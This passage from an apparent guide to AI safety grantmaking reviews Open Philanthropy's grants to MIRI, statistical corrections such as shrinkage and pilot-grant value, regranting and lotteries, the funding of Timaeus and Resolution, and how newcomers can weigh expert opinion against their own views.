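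Soares made a related complaint about the choice of papers. He said the two papers on probability were easy results, and that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. He thought the important part was the discovery that the obvious ways to get the two abilities conflicted, which led to a much stronger result called logical induction. MIRI had also submitted a paper that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing external reviewers, but the funder left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

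He called this an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn the funder that these papers contained little evidence about MIRI's technical output. He thought the funder had applied the warning only to the external reviews and had given the advisors' reviews substantial weight. He also blamed himself for explaining MIRI's reasoning badly. Halfway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI believed, and the summary revealed many misunderstandings. An evaluator should write such a summary in the first week.

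A critic in the effective altruism community replied that MIRI should have sent its best work by academic standards. He argued that MIRI could hardly have had a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. He thought the simplest explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems, doing poor research, or both.

Dewey also doubted that poor communication explained the reviews. Reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had praised the one on self-reasoning software. If they had misunderstood MIRI or disliked its style, he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews. This is a fair answer to the claim that reviewers misunderstood the papers, but it doesn't show that the papers were a good sample of MIRI's work. The comparison with a graduate student therefore applies only to what the funder reviewed.

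### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

In 2017, before the funder increased its support, Dewey published his own estimates. He thought the research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if it reached maturity and other alignment research stayed limited. He lowered this to 10% because he expected other methods, especially training AI to reason in ways people approve of, to make much of the research unnecessary. He thought the funder should support some of this research because few others would. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size.

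In October 2017 the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

| Award | Amount | Period | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Uncertainty about the technical verdict, and MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 | Two years | Similar pros and cons to before; a committee set the amount |
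| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Similar pros and cons to before; a committee set the amount |

Logical induction, the confidential fifth result in the 2016 review, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes the new reviewer as a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding and who was interested in AI safety. The funder had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

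The funder remained sceptical overall, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, and claimed only that it now had a much stronger case for a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable. A single enthusiast can support that modest claim, but how strongly depends on how many other people read the paper, which the funder didn't say. If an outstanding researcher has a 30% chance of loving an important result and a 5% chance of loving an unimportant one, one enthusiastic review has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the result being important. But if ten such researchers read the paper independently and exactly one loves it, the ratio is about 0.4, which is evidence against the result being important.

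A philosopher of science criticised the grant in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The new grant was more than seven times the size of the first but came with a much shorter explanation. No peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper. When the critic asked how the funder had evaluated it, the funder said it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The critic argued that a panel of experts should assess a project's methods and its leaders' expertise, and that an open call would find better projects.

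The complaint about transparency is hard to answer, because outsiders can't weigh an argument they aren't shown. The call for a panel is less persuasive, because the funder had consulted something like a panel the year before and remained sceptical, and was now deliberately giving extra weight to one dissenter. That can be sensible for a funder looking for rare large successes, but it makes publishing the dissenter's reasoning more important.

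The critic who had argued with Soares bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He lost and conceded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought, and the money went to MIRI. But the bet was a poor substitute for a track record, because it was about what the funder would think, not whether the research would help.

The February 2020 grant was MIRI's largest to date (MIRI 2020). Together with money still due from 2019, it covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo supplied $1.46 million of the grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy, so his contribution added little independent evidence that MIRI was a good choice. Open Philanthropy wrote in its short explanation that it saw the pros and cons much as before, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the stronger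 case Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2016 ever appeared.

### The program that failed was a different one

By then, MIRI was working mainly on something the 2016 reviewers had not assessed. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that MIRI was exploring new research directions while continuing agent foundations. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that the new work involved writing software to test ideas. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, that would produce systems people could understand and align. MIRI would not publish the technical details soon. It now kept most of its research private by default, partly to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

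Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody on the team expected the new research to die soon. In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

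MIRI praised two new theories in agent foundations in the same announcement, so it was not passing a verdict on that tradition. One theory describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings, and the other describes how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right. People who cite MIRI's 2020 statement as proof that the 2016 reviewers were right are confusing two programs.

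MIRI later gave agent foundations lower priority. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that public communication and policy change were now MIRI's top priority. MIRI's leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, but had become more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. One researcher, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed and argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

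The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. It praised the team's work and didn't say the theory was wrong.

In late 2025, during MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, an employee assessed the work more favorably. Speaking personally, the employee called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a research push from 2020 and 2021, probably the confidential program, was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The admission of failure deserves more weight than the praise because MIRI was asking for money.

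### How the indicators did

The weakest part of MIRI's argument was the claim that its theory would apply to the systems developers were likely to build. The advisors pointed this out in 2016, warning that the work would probably not help if deep learning succeeded within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are neural networks, and MIRI's leaders have given up on the work because they expected too little time for it to produce useful results. Both facts support the advisors. MIRI could reply that these networks are dangerous because the theory is lacking, but the theory would still have to be developed before it could help.

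MIRI's predictions were less useful. Soares's forecasts of the reviews were fairly accurate, but they could not be used to tell good work from bad. His 2018 statement about the confidential program was closer to a real test because it concerned the research itself. It turned out badly within about two years, though the statement was vague and a few people were still trying to rescue the work.

Endorsements of MIRI's work were mixed. Christiano was relatively optimistic and well informed, but he had worked with MIRI. The logical induction reviewer seems to have been more independent, though nobody outside the funder can check. Dewey gave considerable weight to the enthusiasm of MIRI's staff, whom he considered thoughtful and better informed than most about AI risk. That kind of enthusiasm was almost the only evidence outsiders had about the confidential program. Shlegeris said in *I'm Buck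 Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that most of his technical work was on research that MIRI did not disclose by default. The program's failure is a reason to discount insiders' confidence when nobody else can inspect the work.

Uptake was more informative because it differed between parts of MIRI's research. Dewey noted that agent foundations had few strong advocates among AI researchers. But academics had taken up other problems MIRI had promoted, such as how to specify human values and how to build an AI that accepts correction. Poor communication alone would probably have hurt the uptake of all these topics. Dewey also knew of a possible case of good work with little uptake, since he believed MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory that few philosophers had adopted. Later events don't settle whether agent foundations was another such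 case. The employee's claim about its influence favours MIRI, but the claim concerns discussions of agency, not the design of safer systems.

The expert reviewers' judgment of MIRI's progress holds up fairly well. MIRI wrote in 2024 that the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI was using a harsher standard than the reviewers, so its statement only partly confirms their opinion. The advisors may well have been right about relevance too, but nobody has yet built the kind of AI that MIRI was preparing for, and the funder was wise to call its verdict tentative.

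The funder also expected MIRI to do good in ways it couldn't predict. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book about the dangers of superintelligence, which became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI reported that members of Congress had found it valuable. The book's reception doesn't show that MIRI's mathematics was useful. Someone who agrees with the book will count its reception as a large success for the funder's judgment of the people involved, while someone who thinks the book is alarmist will count its reception as a harm.

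### Were the grants reasonable bets?

A funder can defend a grant that was likely to fail if success would have been valuable enough. Dewey's 10% estimate assumed that the research would reach maturity, which was unlikely. If the grants had a 10% chance of bringing it to maturity, they had about a 1% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. They cost $14.6 million, so they would have been worthwhile if such help was worth more than about $1.5 billion, which is small compared with the harm that both the funder and MIRI feared.

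The disappointing result is also weak evidence about whether the odds were good. A bet with a 10% chance of success fails 90% of the time and one with a 1% chance fails 99% of the time, so a single failure raises the odds that the bet was the worse one by a factor of only 1.1. The grants also supported an unusual approach when few people worked on AI safety full-time, and the funder thought they would bring more researchers into the field.

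The first argument against the grants is that the money might have done more elsewhere. Almost any safety program looks worthwhile when the stakes are this large, so the funder has to compare it with the alternatives. Dewey thought other alignment research was more promising and better at attracting new researchers. But he also said that those programs often lacked people or needed a lot of the funder's time, whereas MIRI could expand as soon as it had the money. This weakens the objection for 2016 and 2017, although the funder could also have saved the money until better programs could use it.

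A more serious problem is that the grants grew while outsiders' ability to check the work shrank. In 2016, the funder could show specialists four papers and hear about a fifth result. By 2020, most of the research was private. Because the grants were for general support, money the funder had justified partly by the quality of logical induction could also pay for a confidential program unrelated to that review. The funder may have known more about that program than it published.

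The first grant is the easiest to defend because it was small compared with what MIRI wanted, and the funder published both its doubts and what might change its mind. The 2017 grant was a reasonable response to new evidence, but the public can't tell how strong that evidence was. The 2020 grant is the hardest to justify from the public record. It was the largest, it came two months after MIRI admitted to disappointing results, and MIRI's leaders gave up on the program as their main focus before the year ended.

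## Decide how much to fund and on what conditions

The earlier steps give a funder an estimate of how much good a program would do and a rough idea of how wrong that estimate could be. Both should affect the size of the grant. Funders who look only at the estimate will tend to give too much to the programs they understand least, because those are the easiest to overrate.

### Correct the estimates before comparing them

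Suppose the funder rates programs against its past grants, so that a program rated 1 does as much good per dollar as the average past grant. The true values of programs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between 0 and 2. The funder rates the proof program at 5, but this rating rests on a long chain of guesses and is typically off by 2. It rates the lie detector at 3, with a typical error of 0.5, because researchers can test more of the case for the detector on present models.

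Both estimates should move back towards the average, and the noisier one should move further. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is

adjusted estimate = m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average value of programs, s is their standard deviation, and e is the typical error of the estimate.

| Program | Estimate | Typical error | s² / (s² + e²) | Adjusted estimate |
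|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof program | 5 | 2 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Lie detector | 3 | 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 2.6 |

The lie detector now ranks higher. A program truly worth 5 would be four standard deviations above the average, so the proof program's rating is more likely due to a large error.

A funder who skips this correction will usually be disappointed, even if its estimates are too low as often as they are too high, because the highest of several estimates is often the highest partly through luck. With ten programs and a typical error of 2, the highest estimate will average about 4.4, but the program with that estimate will be worth only about 1.7 on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Choosing the top program still beats choosing at random, which gives an average of 1, but the funder may pay far too much for it. Shrinkage removes this overestimate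 if the funder has the right figures for m and s.

In AI safety those figures are mostly guesses, because few past grants have known results. Shrinkage also penalises any program that is hard to evaluate, including unusual ones that a funder might especially want to find. If most unusual programs are worthless and a few are extremely valuable, their values vary more, and s should be larger. If s is 3 for the proof program, its estimate shrinks only to 3.8, which again puts it ahead of the lie detector. A cautious funder and an adventurous one may therefore agree about everything except s. Each should write down a value for s before working out which program it favours.

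### What a pilot grant is worth

Funders can sometimes get a better estimate from a pilot grant, a small first grant made mainly to learn whether a larger one is justified.

Suppose the lie detector team wants $3 million. The funder thinks the work has a 10% chance of producing something worth $20 million and a 90% chance of producing nothing. The expected value is $2 million, so funding the whole program would lose $1 million on average. But the team could first spend $300,000 testing the detector on another developer's model. The funder thinks a program that will succeed has a 60% chance of passing this test and a program that will fail has a 10% chance.

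P(pass) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

P(success given pass) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

If the pilot passes, the full grant is worth 0.4 × $20 million − $3 million = $5 million. The pilot has a 15% chance of passing, so the chance to make that grant is worth $750,000, or $450,000 after subtracting the cost of the pilot. If the pilot fails, the chance of success is only about 5%, and the funder should stop.

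The result depends heavily on how often bad programs pass.

| Chance that a bad program passes | Chance of success after a pass | Net value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | $450,000 |
| 20% | 25% | $180,000 |
| 30% | 18% | −$90,000 |

The funder should also not run this pilot if waiting a year for the result would reduce the value of success from $20 million to less than $12.5 million. A funder who expects very powerful AI within a few years may well think a year's delay would reduce the value that much.

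Some programs can't be usefully tested with a small pilot. A team in agent foundations can prove a first theorem whether or not the theory will ever apply to a real machine, so proving it would hardly change the odds that the program succeeds. Other programs need their full staff or computing budget before they can produce anything, or will produce evidence only after the funder has to decide. A small grant may still show whether the team works well together, but that isn't evidence about the idea. The funder has to accept or reject the program at roughly its present odds, or spend the pilot money on more reviewers instead.

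### Betting on a few large successes

The lie detector would probably fail even after a successful pilot, but the $3 million would still be well spent. Hits-based giving applies this reasoning to a whole budget. The funder accepts that most grants will fail and hopes that a few successes will justify the total spending. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, explained the organisation's early interest in AI this way in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He described the risk as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" and said the early bets had turned out well.

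A funder that insists that most of its grants succeed will mostly support research that is likely to work, which somebody else would probably have funded. Hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the chance of a few large successes, can be used to excuse any grant. The funder can always imagine a success large enough to justify the grant, and no single failure counts against a funder that expected failures.

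A long series of failures is still evidence that a funder's success rate is low. If each grant had a 10% chance of a large success, thirty independent grants would all fail only 4% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, they would all fail 74% of the time. Thirty failures would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the 1% figure by about 17. But this requires the funder to be able to recognise a success, which may take decades in AI safety. Berger's main evidence is that the world now looks much as his colleagues predicted, which supports their choice of problem more than their choice of programs.

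A list of a program's successes is weak evidence without the cost of everything else it funded. Manifund (2026), a nonprofit funding platform, argued that a few successes were enough to justify its program. That is true only if those successes were worth more than all its grants cost, including the failures, and would not have happened without its money. To its credit, Manifund also publishes the rest of its grants, so outsiders can check.

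### Spreading the money and paying in stages

Funders can reduce the risk of total failure by supporting several programs, especially if the programs would fail for different reasons. If five programs each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Now suppose all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each program has a 40% chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false. Each program's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 46%. Five teams that study the same kind of model with the same kind of tool may therefore provide much less protection than the funder thinks.

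Spreading money across several programs can leave some with too few people to make progress, and every extra grant takes staff time. A small donor also has less reason to diversify, because other funders already support a range of programs. Someone with $50,000 can reasonably give it all to the program that would use it best.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted that major safety funders probably have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asked how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose most of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would, if anything, have guessed higher. A program with a three-year plan and only one funder of this kind should keep some reserves.

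Paying in stages limits what a funder can lose on each program. If the funder paid the lie detector team $1 million before the test described above and the other $2 million only after a pass, it would lose $100,000 on average, compared with $1 million if it committed all $3 million at the start. The separate pilot does better because it puts less money at risk before there is evidence.

A written stopping rule also helps funders end a program they have become attached to. For example, the funder could agree to stop paying if the detector does no better than a simple classifier on lies from another developer's model. However, milestones, like forecasts, can tempt researchers to choose easy targets, and a team that discovers a better question may feel obliged to finish the original one. The funder can let a team replace a milestone if the team explains what it has learned. It can also pay for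 a few months of work after ending a grant, so that researchers who report a failure don't lose their jobs at once.

### Letting an expert choose, or drawing lots

A funder who can't judge programs can delegate the choice through regranting, in which donors give individual experts a budget and let each decide how to spend it. Manifund has done this in AI safety every year since 2023, and in 2025 it gave its regrantors at least $100,000 each. Manifund (2025) argues that regranting is fast, since money can reach a researcher within a week, and that people deciding alone will take risks that a committee would reject. Regrantors also hear about projects that haven't applied for funding. In 2026 Manifund added that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible if they fund the best opportunity they know of first.

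The donor still has to choose the regrantors, so a novice must now judge people instead of programs. A regrantor who decides alone may also have a conflict of interest that nobody else is in a position to question. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed some past regrants for Manifund and discussed three that fitted the program badly. In one, Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent, but pointed out that a donor who admires the center could give to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the project was only weeks old, and said that a similar, earlier regrant of his was a better example. That regrant paid for a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, and Manifund later listed it among its best.

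A colleague of Richardson's noticed that each of the three regrants was for at least $100,000, came from one very busy person, and went to an established organisation that already had other funders. A donor could ask for a second opinion whenever a regrant is that large or goes to the regrantor's own organisation.

Some grant programs delegate only the choice of whom to consider. The research organisation FAR.AI said in *FAR.AI Grant Program* that it had little capacity to evaluate applications, so it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Relying on nominations saves time but excludes anyone the nominators haven't met.

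If several proposals look about equally good, a funder can draw lots. Fang and colleagues suggested this for the strongest NIH applications because review scores poorly predicted which would produce more. If two proposals have adjusted estimates of 2.0 and 1.9, drawing lots loses 0.05 on average compared with choosing the first. On a $1 million grant, that is like losing $50,000 of the funder's ordinary giving. But reviewers spend no time arguing about the order, and they can't favor a finalist for being famous. If the funder draws lots for many pairs, it can later compare winners with losers to learn what its money achieved, since only chance separated them.

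A lottery throws away information, and it suits a hits-based funder poorly if the average score hides one reviewer's strong enthusiasm. People may also submit more weak proposals if they think luck decides. Funders can limit this by drawing lots only among proposals that reviewers have found good enough to fund.

### How large funders choose

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent a fuller plan and budget. A short video call was usually enough to settle a small grant, while larger ones required further discussion of the funder's main doubts. The funder aimed to decide within about two months.

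According to the call, its list of 21 research areas was biased towards those its evaluators already knew. The call set a high bar for three of the areas, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and a higher bar for new organisations than for other applicants. A program with an unfamiliar idea and no track record would therefore have been less likely to get funding from this call, even if its idea was good.

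The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The project offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About 94% of the rejections came at the first stage, before the in-depth expert review, so if the process rejected an excellent program, it probably did so at that stage.

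The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on temporary grantmakers. Someone who has sometimes been an SFF grantmaker described the process in a comment on Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. SFF hires people who have been in the field for a while, and they spend a month or two investigating before directing millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Applicants receive anonymous feedback and can ask one round of follow-up questions. The commenter wondered why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same, since five well-known safety groups could each use another $10 million.

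Coefficient Giving replied that a good group can lack money for many reasons. The group may want other funders, its latest plans may fall just below the funding bar, or it may be waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to do. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a program with a funding gap has failed someone else's review. Coefficient Giving also said that its new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much longer than answering applications.

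By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in a year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $168 million in 2024. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. But faster decisions leave less time to find mistakes, and the funder says its staff are already short of time.

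In 2025, the former head of an advocacy group that several AI safety funders had turned down complained that none of the major funders used written scoring rubrics for most AI governance grants. He had run grant competitions for homelessness services for five years, where judges awarded points for specific achievements and published the totals. He said that without a rubric, nobody can tell whether a decision reflects a funder's values or its staff's preference for people like themselves. Open Philanthropy did publish a list of considerations for these grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighed them "holistically". Staff at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, scored each application from −5 to +5 without listing what earned points.

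A manager at that fund replied that no functioning fund he knew of had formal criteria, but the critic had already given several examples. Another grantmaker gave the better answer that if funders reward advocates for the number of meetings they hold with officials, advocates will hold more useless meetings. The critic suggested also scoring the quality of the meetings and letting grantmakers overrule the total score if they explain why.

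The critic had a stake in the dispute, and advocacy produces more countable output than research does. A rubric takes little effort and leaves a record the funder can check later, though it won't make reviewers accurate. A funder could use the five links in a program's argument as its rubric and tell each rejected applicant which link it doubted most.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

The best-known success of regranting in AI safety began in August 2023, when four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 to a planned six-month project. Its researchers wanted to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, using a mathematical theory that few people had applied to alignment. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland. That gave Hubinger information that other funders lacked, but also a personal tie to the applicant.

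The grant was a kind of pilot. According to Richardson, success meant finding out whether the approach was worth pursuing, not producing major results. The team founded Timaeus, which received $455,000 from SFF later that year and two grants totalling about $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, and in July Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution became public.

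Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. In its launch post, Resolution argued that, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, experiments at AI companies are unlikely to show that things will go well. It wants theory to provide reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in tests will keep doing so in situations nobody can control. It knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it will pursue several, and it admits that all could fail. It also hopes AI will do much of this research, because models have become better at running experiments and solving mathematical problems, but it isn't confident that this will work in time.

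The founders gave two main reasons for building one large organisation. Ideas from one line of research may fill gaps in another, and separate groups that share findings every six months would have few chances to find such combinations before superintelligence arrives. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models. The founders recognise that people working together may drift towards the same ideas, so they plan to give research directors a lot of independence.

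Coefficient Giving, the funder, wrote that it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, and that the grant supports a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, to scale up rigorous alignment research. Irving was previously chief scientist at AISI. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

Resolution gets $108 million of the $160 million as a base, and the other $52 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. These conditions keep money from sitting unused, but they don't depend on whether the research works. Resolution says it will use the grant to speed up progress or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Either result could be very valuable, but unless somebody defines failure in advance, almost any outcome could count as a success. The funder may have agreed on research milestones privately.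 If it hasn't, it could ask each research director what they expect to show by the end of 2027 and what result would persuade them to close their line of work.

### Does later funding show that the research worked?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grant to Timaeus like an early investment in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that return, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

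Manifund acknowledges that the 20% is uncertain. If the right share is 5%, the stake is worth about $1.9 million. Keeping the 20% but counting only the $108 million base reduces the stake's value to about $5.2 million.

A deeper flaw in the comparison with startups is that later donors to a research program may never find out whether it made AI safer. A startup's investors eventually find out whether it makes a profit, and its value falls if it doesn't. Later donors may also be influenced by earlier ones. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning later grants. If so, those grants resulted partly from the first one and can't fully confirm that it was a good choice.

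Able, well-connected founders can attract money even if their theory is wrong. Suppose a sound theory has a 30% chance of leading to a large later grant and an unsound one has a 15% chance. The later grant would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise a funder's confidence in the theory from 10% to about 18%. Here the ratio may be lower, because Coefficient Giving mentions Irving but not Timaeus in its explanation.

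The research itself is better evidence. Richardson thought Timaeus's papers had confirmed its central idea, that sudden changes during training exist and matter, and shown that the approach was worth pursuing. But Richardson worked for Manifund and described the review as low-confidence opinions. Resolution's founders, who included Timaeus's leaders, acknowledged in their launch post that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, Timaeus included, had yet affected how developers train their largest models.

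The 2023 grant succeeded as a pilot because it helped the team learn enough to justify a larger investment. Hoogland said it also let the team start months earlier, though Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding without the grant. We don't yet know whether the research will make AI safer.

### Keep score

Funders can learn from their grants only if they know what they expected. For each grant, the person recommending it should write down a few probabilities before the money goes out, and set a date for checking them. The funder might record this for the lie detector:

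| Outcome | Probability | Check in |
|---|---|---|
| An outside group repeats the main result | 60% | 1 year |
| The detector beats a simple classifier on unfamiliar lies | 35% | 1 year |
| The team abandons the method and says why | 30% | 2 years |
| A leading developer uses the detector | 10% | 3 years |

A funder can learn very little about its forecasting from one grant, but can start to see a pattern after twenty. If it gives each of twenty independent outcomes a 30% chance, about six should happen. If the forecasts were accurate, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing two or fewer, so seeing that few would suggest overconfidence. The funder can then use Brier scores to compare which grantmakers forecast best.

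The reasons for a grant are worth recording as well as the numbers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) sets out the case for a grant to the prediction market company Manifold, including doubts about whether the project was the best use of the team's time. An addendum two months later reports that the grantmaker had become more confused about the grant's value. Readers can see what changed because the original reasons are public.

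Someone who didn't recommend the grant should review it, and the reviews should cover every grant or a random sample. Manifund picked its 2026 success stories after asking an AI model to rank its past regrants by how well they had turned out. This is a good way to find the best grants, but a funder could learn at least as much from the lowest-ranked ones. A funder that says it expects most of its grants to fail should have many failures to describe. One commenter asked Coefficient Giving to reflect publicly on its old grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thought looked terrible in hindsight.

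Rejected applicants are the hardest to follow, but without them a funder can't tell whether it chose well. A 40% success rate among grantees is much less impressive if 40% of rejected applicants also produced something useful. The Alignment Project rejected 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, and it could ask those applicants in two years what became of their ideas. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, can help a funder find out who else supported them. The comparison should account for grantees having money that many rejected applicants didn't. If the rejected group did nearly as well without it, the funder should reconsider how it chooses.

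## Choose a program to join as a newcomer

Unlike a funder, a newcomer has to commit months or years to a single program. They could study the field first, until they are no longer a novice, but that is slow. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compares it to a PhD, in which a student takes several years to form an independent view of one narrow subject. Newcomers therefore have to choose their first program before they have the expertise to choose well, and must decide how far to rely on people who have that expertise.

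### The case for deferring

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should almost always adopt the balance of informed opinion, giving their own view no more weight than that of one other person who is equally likely to be right, and much less than an expert's.

His main argument uses two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60%. Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they have no better reason than the onlooker to favour either judgment. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves convinces him, he counts the leaves twice, since his original 80% already took them into account.

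By this argument, a newcomer who has read about AI safety for three months and feels sure that only mathematical proofs can make AI safe should put little trust in that feeling. Researchers who reject the proof program probably already know the arguments that convinced the newcomer. A newcomer who has found a new argument can show it to those researchers and see how many change their minds.

One objection is that whole fields can be wrong. Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* that bad incentives sometimes produce mistakes an outsider can spot. Lewis replied that a flawed group of experts usually still does better than an outsider. In his experience, even people known for being correctly contrarian are wrong more often than right, though they are right more often than chance would predict. Another objection is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject views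 as strong as his, so following his rule seems to require giving it up. Lewis had no full answer, and proposed exempting the rule from itself.

For a newcomer, it is harder to find the balance of opinion. Lewis gave the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether far more powerful explosives were possible. Explosives experts would have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A newcomer to AI safety similarly has to decide how much weight to give machine learning researchers, safety researchers and mathematicians. Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 of them, found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

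Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer in such cases. A newcomer who follows this advice shouldn't be 90% sure of the proof program, but they can't use it to decide which program to join.

### The case for a view of one's own

If everyone defers, the balance of opinion contains less information. A reader of Lewis's essay described a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer.

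If 100 people guess in turn and each gives half the weight to the average of the earlier guesses, the crowd's final average is about as accurate as that of 42 people who guessed alone. If each gives it 90% of the weight, the final average is only about as accurate as that of two or three. Most people in the crowd still guess better than they would have alone, so nobody has a selfish reason to stop deferring.

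Nanda considered four reasons for newcomers to form their own views. The most obvious is that their beliefs would be more accurate, but he was unconvinced because it isn't hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer. He thought independent views helped the community, but that helping in this way deserved at most 5% of his effort. He cared more about the quality of research and about motivation, since people struggle to work on something they don't believe in.

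In his argument about quality, he imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each a 10% chance of being right. But research involves many small decisions every day, and someone who fully adopts one researcher's view will make those decisions better than someone who tries to follow ten views at once. So picking one at random and committing to it is the better bet, even though that view is probably wrong.

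### Act on one view and report another

Lewis and Nanda both recommend keeping two estimates. The first is what a person believes "by my lights", based on the arguments and evidence they have examined. The second is what they believe all things considered, after taking other people's views into account. Lewis recommends reporting the first and acting on the second.

A newcomer might say, "My own estimate is that the proof program has a 20% chance of mattering, but the people I trust are more doubtful, so I'm treating it as 15%." A listener can then combine the 20% with other people's independent estimates. If the newcomer reported only the 15%, a listener who had already consulted those trusted people might count their doubts twice.

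Lewis shows how this goes wrong by adding Charlie, who is 40% confident that the tree is an oak. The three original estimates average 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam, and reports only her new estimate, Charlie will calculate an average of 60% because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

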